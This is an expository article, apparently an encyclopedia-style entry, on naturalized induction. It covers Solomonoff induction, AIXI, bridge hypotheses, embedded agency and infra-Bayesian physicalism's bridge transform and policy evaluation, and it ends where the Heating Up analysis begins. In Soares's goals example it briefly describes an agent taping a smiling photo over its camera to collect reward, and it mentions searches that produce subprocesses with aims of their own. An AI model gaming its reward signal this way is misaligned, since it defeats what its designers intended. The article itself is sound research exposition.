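# Infra-Bayesian physicalism as an answer to the problem of naturalized induction

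## The problem: an agent that is part of the world it learns about

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a universe that it is part of. The name comes from a small literature on the theory of artificial agents, but the problem applies to any physical thing that forms beliefs. The standard mathematical accounts of ideal learning, Solomonoff induction and the agent called AIXI, avoid the problem by placing the learner outside the world. The two are connected only by a stream of observations and, in AIXI's case, a stream of actions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, is an attempt to do without this separation. The older theories are the easiest way to see what such a theory has to achieve, because they are precise enough to show exactly where they leave the learner out.

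### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method predicts the next bit of a sequence that could come from any computer program. Every program gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. When a new bit arrives, the method discards every program that would have printed a different one. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that would print a 1 next. Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32. If the 3-bit program would print a 1 next and the others a 0, the probability of a 1 is two thirds.

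Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restates the task behind this method as a scoring rule. Let Mₜ be the bit that a machine M prints on turn t, and Aₜ the probability that a predictor A gave to that bit being a 1. The predictor's score on M is

S(A, M) = Σₜ [ Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ) ]

and its overall score adds these up over all machines, simple ones counting for more:

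SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−ℓ(M)) · S(A, M)

On each turn, one of the two terms in the brackets is zero, and the other is the logarithm of the probability that A gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecast of one half loses 1 point whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.99 loses about 0.015 points if the event happens and 6.6 if it doesn't.

Solomonoff induction does very well on this measure because it is a weighted mixture of predictors. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that such a mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a member of weight w gives it, so the mixture's log probability is never more than −log w below that member's. A member with weight 2^(−1000) can therefore lead by at most 1,000 points, however long the sequence runs. Researchers still treat the method as an ideal, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal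 Induction* (2026) contains a proof that a predictor can beat it only by having information about the data built in beforehand.

Sterkenburg is less enthusiastic about the whole enterprise, partly because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it and, at each step, prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, so no computable world can contain it.

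AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds action. On each turn k the agent sends out an action aₖ and gets back an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hypotheses are now programs q that take the agent's actions as input, run on a fixed universal machine U. For a given course of actions, observations and rewards up to a final turn m, let W be the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

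W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

AIXI's choice is then

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

where the square brackets show what each operation ranges over. Read from the right, the formula takes the weight of each possible future, multiplies it by the total reward still to come, and works back to the present, summing over what the world might send and maximizing over what the agent might do. Hutter argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that this amounts to a mathematical "solution" of the problem of artificial intelligence, though one that no computer could run.

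Both constructions assume a Cartesian boundary, meaning that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and observations. In Solomonoff's case, nothing on M's tape depends on A. AIXI interacts with q only by sending it actions and receiving observations and rewards. The program q may be anything computable, but it cannot alter the rule by which AIXI picks its next action. Every later "max" in the formula assumes that the agent will still be intact and maximizing. Hutter himself now describes AIXI this way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to suspect that the game is running him.

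### The anvil and the bridge

The label is older than that paper. Rob Bensinger used it in a series of posts from 2013 and 2014 that developed ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger contrasts "Cartesian" reasoners with a method, still to be found, that would let a reasoner treat itself and its data as reducible to the physics it posits.

His usual example is the anvil problem, in which a robot running AIXI lifts an anvil over its own head. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that prints observations forever, so AIXI can only compare what it would see after the anvil lands. It cannot consider that it might no longer exist to see anything. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger's dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI, the defender proposes admitting programs that halt. Bensinger replies that halting takes an extra instruction, so some program that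 prints the same history and then continues will be shorter, and no past observation can be evidence against it. The defender then suggests that an endless run of zeros could represent death, since an inductor that had seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger grants the example but doubts that a real agent's complicated history would taper off so neatly just before the agent reached a cliff.

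AIXI's defender has a fair case on anvils alone, since an agent that expects no further reward will behave much like one that expects to die. Bensinger's point about memory is harder to answer. AIXI always predicts that its future actions will follow from its present memories, correctly updated. That prediction would be false if a blow scrambled its memory but left its camera working. At best, AIXI could approximate the damage with a program that ignores or garbles its later actions, which treats a fault in the agent as a fault in the outside world.

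According to Bensinger, AIXI lacks a flexible bridge rule. A bridge rule is the part of a hypothesis that translates between the physical world and the agent's observations and actions. Suppose the agent's physics consists of quantum fields, with values across space and time, while its data are camera pixels, such as the amount of red in row 40, column 12. The fields have no pixel labels. To use the data as evidence about the physics, the agent needs a rule that identifies a patch of the fields as the camera's sensor and converts the state of that patch into numbers. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), the first post of Bensinger's series, describes the gap between physics and data as a type error, and uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a bridge rule that the agent holds with some probability and can revise.

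The post uses a toy case to show why the choice of bridge matters. An agent named Cai sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, and supposes that it lives on a three-by-three grid of black, white and gray tiles. One hypothesis has a simple bridge (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta) but laws of physics full of exceptions. Another has a single simple law, by which neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a more complicated bridge, in which gray tiles to the north look cyan, as black ones do. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far but make different predictions about what comes next. The agent therefore needs some way to weigh simplicity in the physics against simplicity in the bridge. Both extremes are absurd, since unlimited freedom in the bridge would allow the universe to be a single apricot whose atoms each connect to some complicated experience,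 while no freedom would require the world to consist of objects shaped like the agent's own sensations. Bensinger conceded in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014) that bridge hypotheses are awkward, because a designer who draws a permanent line between them and physical hypotheses may set the complexity penalty wrongly on one side.

AIXI does contain a kind of bridge between the physical world and observations. A program that predicts pixels by simulating fields must end with a routine that finds the camera in the simulation and reads off its pixels, and the length of that routine lowers the program's weight. But the last step is fixed, because AIXI always treats the program's output as the observation. No hypothesis can add that the thing receiving those observations is a particular piece of the simulated matter.

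### Soares's three questions

Soares wanted to state the naturalized problem as exactly as the scoring rule states Solomonoff's induction problem. This would require a set of environments, a distribution over that set, and a score, and he found no satisfactory candidate for any of the three.

Scoring an algorithm against all Turing machines would be strange, because almost none of them contain a running copy of it. The natural set is the machines that embed the algorithm, since those are the environments it could find itself in, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for a machine to embed an algorithm. The set must also include the real world. Present physics looks computable to any finite precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and Soares did not want to build today's science into the definition of learning.

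It is hard to say how the agent should be scored in such an environment. Solomonoff's predictor can only predict, but an agent inside the world can also build itself a new sensor or rearrange its surroundings until they become easy to forecast, and it is unclear whether either should improve its score. The environment can also change the agent's internal workings, and the boundary between agent and environment can move.

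The scores must be averaged over some distribution, which should presumably give simple worlds more weight, as before. But 2^(−ℓ) is a weighting of programs, so if "possible realities" turn out to be some other kind of object, a different simplicity measure will be needed.

Cutting Solomonoff induction down to a size that would fit in the world does not help, as a short argument by Soares shows. Suppose an inductor considers only machines with descriptions shorter than l bits that run for at most t steps between turns. To make a forecast, it has to run them all, which takes more than t steps. With l = 20 there are about a million descriptions, so the total could be a million times t. But the inductor is part of its environment, which has to carry out those same steps within the same turn. The true environment therefore runs for more than t steps per turn and is not among the machines considered,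 so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising t does not fix this, because it also raises the number of steps the inductor needs.

Having no hypothesis that describes the true world may do little harm to prediction alone, because the bound on how much worse a mixture can predict than its members holds for any sequence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that when the truth has no weight in the prior, beliefs can oscillate forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and conclusions about hidden variables or causes can be wrong. They add that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume that the truth has some weight. The prediction bound is therefore not enough for an agent that has to act on its picture of the world.

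Acting raises another problem, which Soares illustrates with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, and action X opens the box and takes all ten. Finding X requires an enormous computation to reverse a hash. The box also has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gets too hot. The payoff is 1 for P, 10 for X, and 0 for overheating, whatever the agent does. Two agents could both output X and get different rewards because one overheated while computing it. No program that receives only the agent's actions can represent this. Listing heat as a second action would not help, since the agent heats up by thinking and does not choose its temperature. To score an agent in this game, one has to find it in the environment and then determine what it could have done on that hardware, but it is unclear what "could have" means for a deterministic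 agent in a deterministic world.

His last example concerns goals. Rewards arrive through the agent's senses, so an agent rewarded for smiling faces on its camera does well to tape a photograph of one in front of the lens. Suppose instead that the agent has an objective goal about the world, such as making diamond, scored by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The agent's model of the world is a Turing machine with a history of inputs and outputs, so to compute the score it must identify which marks on the machine's tape represent carbon atoms. If the best model turns out to be quantum mechanical, it may contain nothing that exactly matches the word "atom", only patterns that behave like atoms most of the time. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. It is a version of the bridge problem in which the agent must connect its model to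 what it values rather than to what it sees.

### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant, also at MIRI, use two characters to put these puzzles in a wider frame. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI is the theory of agents like Alexei, and nobody has one for agents like Emmy.

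"Embedded Agency" divides the problem into four subproblems, which it treats as facets of a single problem. Decision theory is the problem of defining what it means to choose when the choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it can already deduce that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero, and the expected value of taking the five comes out as 0/0. Embedded world-models is the problem of representing a world that contains the agent and is too big to fit in its head. Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself, including its own future self. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole, for instance when a search for good plans produces a process with aims of its own.

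Naturalized induction is one of the problems of embedded world-models. Others are how to reason about logical facts the agent has not yet worked out, and how to handle the crisis that follows when a better theory drops the objects the agent cared about. Soares's diamond example is close to the last of these, while the Heating Up game also involves decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI's model of the environment as having a slot into which the agent fits. They sketch a replacement, taken from Bensinger, with three parts: what the agent knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. They are not sure that this structure is right, and remark that babies do not seem to learn this way.

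Work on AIXI itself has since moved toward agents like Emmy. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, which is to predict the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that some contrived sequences of actions would stop this predictor from learning even a world that merely echoes each action back, and that rescaling its forecasts to sum to one fixes the problem in deterministic worlds. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use hypotheses that are whole "universes", which generate the agent's behavior along with everything else. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle lets the true universe, agent included, count among the hypotheses. This answers the zero-probability argument but requires an agent with unlimited computing power. Each universe also still produces a record of actions and observations,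 with the channel between agent and world marked in advance. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Wyeth and Hutter mention as a "more extreme" departure, leaves this channel out of the description of the world, so the agent has to be located there afterwards.

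## How the theory finds the agent inside a physical world

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes both the physical world and the outputs of various programs. An operation called the bridge transform determines which of these programs the physical world runs, and an agent that knows its own source code can check whether its program is among them. This depends on infra-Bayesian belief, a looser kind of belief than a probability distribution, which Kosoy and Appel had already developed for agents that cannot fully describe their environment.

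### Beliefs as sets

As Soares showed in his argument about bounded inductors, an agent inside the world cannot include the true world among its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the subject, traces this to irreflexivity, the inability of an agent to specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent itself. Kosoy's overview of her research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), adds that if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, she enters an infinite loop.

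One reader of the introduction objected that a learner can sometimes learn a rule without being able to simulate it. Suppose a learner must decide whether an unknown function returns the size of a graph's largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to each other) or its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections between them). Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one the function returns by submitting a graph in which all n points are connected to each other. The function will return n if it measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it very unlikely that any class of hypotheses we could write down and learn from would contain an exact description of the universe.

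Being right about part of the world would be enough for the agent, but a Bayesian agent may fail to manage even that. Kosoy explained why to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 episode of his podcast AXRP. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, but no hypothesis in its prior describes the bits on odd days. A Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, perhaps by treating each as a fair coin. If two thirds of them are zeros, the agent may never settle on the right rule for the even days, because a hypothesis that is wrong about the even days can gain weight by fitting the odd days better.

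An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for the even days and leave the odd days open. It is a set of distributions that all follow the rule on even days and together cover every possibility on odd days. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, meaning it assigns no single probability to them. It judges each course of action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least that well. Averaging over the set would produce a single distribution and lose this guarantee.

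A betting example from the introduction illustrates the rule. Omega, an excellent predictor, will ask one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, expects to gain 5 cents on average, and bets. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475). Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also gives each question even odds, but her set contains every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Any bet she could make loses money under some member of the set. Refusing costs nothing under any of them, so she refuses.

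Such caution is useful only if the set rules out some distributions, because an agent that considered every distribution possible would find that every action had the same worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for simple one-step decisions. The agent can combine hypotheses by weighting them, as a Bayesian would, or by pooling the distributions they contain without weights and preparing for the worst. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret (how far it fell short of the best policy) was lower than that of the classical agents.

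Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a slightly more general kind of set. Its members are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than one. The set must be closed and convex, so that any mixture of two members is also a member. It must also contain every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members. If Θ is such a set and L(x) is the loss in outcome x, the expected loss is

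Θ(L) = max[θ ∈ Θ] Σₓ θ(x) · L(x)

When losses are zero or more, shrinking a contribution cannot raise its sum, so the smaller members never affect the maximum. They become useful later, when the bridge transform deletes weight.

### One belief about programs and physics

Someone who types 127 × 43 into a pocket calculator without knowing the answer is uncertain about a fact of arithmetic and a fact of physics, namely which digits will light up. These uncertainties are connected. If the product is 5,461, the display will show 5461, and if it were 5,471, the display would show that. Assuming the calculator works, she can rule out a mismatch even though she cannot yet rule out either number.

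A physicalist hypothesis expresses this kind of connection for a whole world. The arithmetical side is Γ, the set of computational universes. Each member of Γ assigns an output to every program, so with three programs that each output one bit, Γ has eight members. At most one of the eight is correct, but the agent does not know which because it has not run all the programs. Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that the theory can assign them one anyway, since the agent will never see evidence against it.

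The physical side is Φ, the set of ways the physical world could be. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one might describe the world as particles and another as fields. A member of Φ can be an entire history instead of the state at one moment. Nothing in Φ has to be labeled as a camera, an observation or an agent.

The hypothesis, Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. For the calculator, Θ contains all contributions that give weight only to pairs in which the program's output matches the display. Θ therefore doesn't restrict what the product is, but it does require the display to show it.

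Filan asked how much of this entanglement a designer would have to specify by hand. Kosoy answered that the prior should include hypotheses of every kind, even some with no entanglement, and that their probabilities should then be updated on the evidence. She wants the prior to give simpler hypotheses more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The 2021 theory does not define such a prior, although she thought it would not be hard to construct one.

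### The bridge transform

Under the theory, a world runs a program if changing the program's output would change how the world looks. If the world would look the same whatever the output, nothing in it has to depend on the program.

The bridge transform makes this comparison exact. It takes a belief about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x). The new element, α, is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open, so a smaller α means that the physical world settles more facts about computations. Kosoy and Appel call α the physically manifest facts about computations. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical world has settled that output, and the program counts as a realized computation.

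A contribution θ over such triples belongs to the bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) is zero unless y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

The first condition requires the true computational universe to be compatible with the physical world. The second tests what happens when the function s replaces each computational universe with another, leaving α and x unchanged. If the replacement falls outside α, it is incompatible with the physical world, so we delete its weight. We then drop α, and what remains must already be possible under the original hypothesis. This means that the outputs of programs can vary freely within α without contradicting what the agent believes about physics.

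If s leaves everything unchanged, the second condition requires that θ, without α, belong to Θ. The transform therefore adds information about which programs run and leaves the original belief intact. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part I*, an appendix to the 2021 theory, proves that dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ.

The definition is much simpler for a contribution that puts all its weight on one triple. If Θ contains the contribution with a weight of one on a pair (y, x), we say that Θ allows that pair. The transform then allows the triple (y, α, x) exactly when y is in α and Θ allows (y′, x) for every y′ in α.

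Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the output. Γ is {0, 1}, and Θ allows two pairs: output 0 with a screen showing 0, and output 1 with a screen showing 1. If the screen shows 0, the only possible α is {0}, so the world runs the program. α could be {0, 1}, which would mean that the world leaves the output open, only if Θ also allowed output 1 with a screen showing 0.

Now suppose the screen is stuck at 0 whatever the program does. Θ allows a screen showing 0 with either output, so α can be {0, 1}, and the program may be unrealized. But {0} also passes the test if the output is 0, because a smaller α has fewer pairs to check. The transform can therefore show that a world runs a program, but it can never show that a world does not. Kosoy and Appel accepted this because a more detailed description might always reveal something that the first one missed, such as a chip behind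 the stuck screen that runs the program after all. (*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 post, revises the transform to remove this one-sidedness.)

A physical world can also contain information about programs without running any of them. Suppose programs A and B each output one bit, and a screen shows only whether the outputs match. When it shows "same", the largest possible α contains two universes, one where both outputs are 0 and one where both are 1. The world therefore determines that the outputs match, but not what either output is. If a hypothesis left B out, the screen would carry no information about A. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) proves that leaving out programs in this way can lose information about the remaining ones but never add any.

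It is less clear why the second condition should range over every function s. Members of Γ are tables of outputs, and s may map one table to another without regard to which program produced which output. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by the mathematical properties that follow from it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later extension of the theory, describes this use of all functions as not yet "fully principled". The post relies mostly on the fact that, for any two computational universes, some s turns one into the other, so its results might still hold if the definition changed.

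### When the physical evidence is uncertain

Many physical traces of a computation are unreliable. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.7 if a program outputs 0 and 0.2 if it outputs 1. The agent knows these probabilities but has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Does the world run the program?

We can split the lamp's behavior into a part that depends on the program's output and a part that does not. Whatever the output, the lamp is lit with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.3. These minimums add up to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 goes to "lit" if the output is 0 and to "off" if it is 1. The lamp behaves as if its state were independent of the output half the time and determined by the output the other half.

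The bridge transform contains a contribution that matches this description:

| Output y | Open universes α | Lamp x | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | lit | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | off | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0} | lit | 0.5 |

If we ignore α, the lamp is lit with probability 0.7 according to the rows, as it should be for output 0. Now let s replace output 0 with output 1. The third row disappears because 1 is not in {0}. The first two rows leave weights of 0.2 on "lit" and 0.3 on "off", which do not exceed the 0.2 and 0.8 that the hypothesis gives for output 1. The remaining weights total only 0.5, so they no longer form a probability distribution. This is why the theory also needs contributions, whose weights can total less than 1.

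In any contribution in the transform, the weight on a lit lamp with α = {0, 1} is at most 0.2, because it must remain allowed when the output is changed to 1, where the lamp is lit with probability 0.2. The weight on an unlit lamp with α = {0, 1} is at most 0.3, because it must remain allowed when the output is changed to 0, where the lamp is off with probability 0.3. The program is therefore unrealized (α = {0, 1}) with probability at most 0.5.

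In general, by Proposition 2.6 of the theory, the greatest probability that the program is unrealized is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The greatest probability is 0 for the working screen, where the distance is 1, and 1 for the stuck screen, where the distance is 0.

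### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Suppose a Bayesian agent assigns probability p to a program outputting 0 and 1 − p to it outputting 1, and the screen is stuck. What happens physically doesn't depend on the program's output, so the maximum probability of "unrealized" should be 1, but the bridge transform gives a different answer.

Let m be the weight that some contribution places on α = {0, 1}. If s changes every output to 0, all of m moves to output 0, to which the hypothesis assigns only probability p. If s changes every output to 1, m moves to output 1, which has only probability 1 − p. So m can be at most the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.9, the greatest probability of "unrealized" is 0.1. With p = 1 it is 0, so a program whose output the agent is sure of would count as running in every possible world, however weakly the physics was connected to it.

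The members with a total of one are even more restricted. The weight on output 0 plus any weight moved there from output 1 can be at most p, and a similar limit applies in the other direction. As a result, a contribution with weight m on "unrealized" can have a total of at most 1 − m. If its total is one, m is zero, and the program certainly runs. A Knightian belief avoids this because it can put a full weight of one on either output, so the total can stay at one when s moves the weight from one to the other.

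The theory therefore defines running a program partly in terms of the agent's own ignorance. A hypothesis can be used to determine whether a world computes 2 + 2 only if it leaves open what 2 + 2 is. Without this requirement, which may seem odd in an account of what physical objects do, there would be no alternative output to compare with the actual one.

Averaging can also destroy information when an agent has several hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis the screen shows a program's output, and under another it shows the opposite digit. The world runs the program under both. But an even mixture of the two gives each digit a 50% chance whatever the program outputs, so the prediction no longer depends on the program. The theory avoids this by applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately. It then drops the physical states, which differ between hypotheses, and averages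 the resulting beliefs about y and α. Averaging with ordinary probabilities is safe at that stage because the transform has already determined which programs may be running under each hypothesis.

### How the agent locates itself

The agent is also a program, G, which takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. Kosoy and Appel assume that G has access to its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard technique called quining. The facts that Γ covers include G's output on each input, so the agent can reason about which inputs a hypothetical world runs G on. Those inputs are what the agent would experience in that world.

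In Kosoy's example from the interview with Filan, an agent is about to see either a red room or a green room and will then raise its left or right hand. This gives four computational universes: LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is G's action in the red room and the second is its action in the green room. Under one hypothesis, the raised hand depends only on the first letter. If the left hand goes up, the largest possible α is {LL, LR}. G raises its left hand in the red room in both of these universes, but its action in the green room differs between them. So the world runs G on the red room, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see red.

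The hypothesis has to connect G's outputs to physical events, and the bridge transform derives the agent's observations from that connection. This replaces the bridge rule that AIXI needs, so the hypothesis does not identify a sensor or explain how to read it. The inference also works in reverse. An agent that has seen a red room has learned that the true world runs G on that input.

The method does not count copies. A world either runs G on a given history or does not, perhaps with some probability, and ten identical copies have no more weight than one. Kosoy defends this on the grounds that she sees no principled way to decide what counts as a second copy. Two servers in separate rooms may seem to be two copies of an AI, but it is harder to say whether two servers side by side are, or one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. The method does distinguish copies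 with different experiences, since a world can run G on both the red room and the green room.

In the 2021 theory, Φ is a set of classical states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the method to an agent and environment that obey quantum mechanics. Its hypothesis gives each measurable quantity its standard quantum probabilities but assumes nothing about how different quantities are correlated. The result resembles the many-worlds interpretation, because the universe can run the agent on several incompatible histories. The probabilities do not exactly match those of the textbook account, in which each observation has one outcome. But if an observation is very unlikely on that account, the hypothesis allows the probability that no copy of the agent makes it to be close to one.

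## How the agent judges policies and outcomes, and where it departs from updateless decision theory

A physicalist agent chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history it might face. To compare policies, it needs a loss for each possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel define this loss, L(y, α), for a computational universe y and a set α of the computational universes compatible with the physical world.

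To evaluate a policy π, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis and averages the results into one belief about such pairs, B. It then discards every contribution in B that puts weight on a pair inconsistent with π. Among the contributions left, it takes the worst expected loss:

Loss(π) = max[θ] Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α), over all θ in B with weight only on pairs consistent with π

The best policy is the one for which this number is smallest. Take the agent that sees a red or a green room and then raises a hand. Suppose it gives weight 0.75 to a hypothesis under which the world runs the agent's program G on the red room, and 0.25 to one under which the world runs G on the green room. In the red room, its loss is 0.2 for raising the left hand and 0.6 for the right. In the green room, it is 0.8 for the left and 0.4 for the right. The policy "left in red, right in green" has a loss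 of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25, the lowest of the four possible policies.

The method works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior. If an agent gave itself a 10% chance of raising its right hand, discarding the cases where it doesn't would leave a weight of at most 0.1, so a disaster with a loss of 1 would count as only 0.1. Actions would look safe merely because the agent did not expect to take them. A Knightian belief avoids this problem because it can put a weight of 1 on either action.

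### Updateless decision theory

Choosing a policy in advance is the central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Dai's agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It cares about how certain programs run, and one of them may be the physical universe, with S as a subroutine. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

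Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

where E is one way for all those programs to run, U(E) is its utility, and P_Y(E) is its probability if S returns Y on input X.

The agent does not explicitly update its probabilities on what it sees. Counterfactual mugging, a problem that *Timeline of decision theory* credits to Vladimir Nesov, shows the effect most clearly. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would pay on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If Omega is never wrong, an agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even after seeing heads. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that agents following the two most common decision theories refuse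 at that point, although they would have favored agreeing to pay beforehand.

Dai's original agent picks one output for the input it has received. Dai later described a game in which this seemed to fail. Two identical agents with the same goals receive different inputs and do best only if their outputs differ, but reasoning about one output at a time does not settle which agent should give which output. The repaired agent, described in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It then gives the output that the best mapping assigns to the input it receives.

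Infra-Bayesian physicalism has a lot in common with updateless decision theory. Its agent also judges whole policies by its prior, and Kosoy described the formalism to Filan as updateless. Dai's agent finds itself in a similar way, by looking for the places where a world program calls S, the agent's own program. But Dai left open how the agent estimates the mathematical consequences of an output and how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. Kosoy and Appel propose Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs for the first problem and a loss that depends directly on computations for the second.

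### Copies with false memories

Infra-Bayesian physicalism and UDT differ on which pairs (y, α) are consistent with a policy π. The definition that Kosoy and Appel call naive follows UDT and requires G's output in y to match π on every history. This makes the agent responsible for every copy of itself, including copies that someone has started with invented memories.

Their preferred "fair" definition requires G to match π only on histories that meet two conditions. First, at every earlier step in the history, G must take the recorded action in every member of α, which means the physical world ran G at those steps. Second, the results of any programs the agent has run on its computer must match y. For example, if the computer reported that a program returned 1, the program must return 1 in y.

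Suppose a kitchen robot tests some mushrooms in the morning and decides at noon whether to serve them. At noon it remembers running the test and reading "safe". It gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the ordinary world, the memory is real and the mushrooms are safe. In the forged world, nobody ran the robot's program in the morning. Someone started it at noon with a false memory of the test, and the mushrooms are poisonous. The losses, which depend on what happens to the guests, are:

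| | Serve | Throw away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0 | 0.3 |
| Forged world | 1 | 0.3 |

Under the naive definition, serving the mushrooms has a loss of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 and throwing them away has a loss of 0.3, so the robot throws them away. Under the fair definition, the policy does not constrain the copy in the forged world, so the robot assumes the worst about that copy's action. The forged world therefore adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the loss of either policy. Serving the mushrooms then has a loss of 0.5 and throwing them away has a loss of 0.65, so the robot serves them.

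If the forged world really is that likely, the naive robot does better, because the fair robot's copy will poison the guests. Kosoy accepts this because learning requires an agent to trust its memory. The naive robot acts on its test only if the forged world has a weight below 0.3, while the fair robot acts on it whatever the weight. For any experiment, a prior could give enough weight to forged memories of the result to make the experiment useless, so nobody could prove that an agent like the naive robot learns from experience.

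A memory can be true despite a gap in consciousness. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can go to sleep and still have a continuous history, as long as its sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. But a history fails the test if it contains an action that G would not have taken.

Under the fair definition, an agent that cares about its average winnings still pays in counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands tails, the agent's life before the toss was real, and only the observation of heads is false. The definition depends on the agent's earlier actions, not on whether its latest observation is true, so the policy still determines what Omega predicts.

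Kosoy and Appel called the fair definition tentative. Their one result in its favor was that consistency with a policy depends only on what the policy does on histories it could reach. They hoped later theorems about learning would also support the definition.

### Changing the policy but not the program

Both definitions vary the policy while G's source code stays the same. This causes a problem in Soares's Heating Up game, where two programs with the same policy can earn different rewards because one overheats while working out how to open the box and loses everything. Kosoy and Appel do not discuss this game, so the analysis below is an application of their definitions, not a result of theirs.

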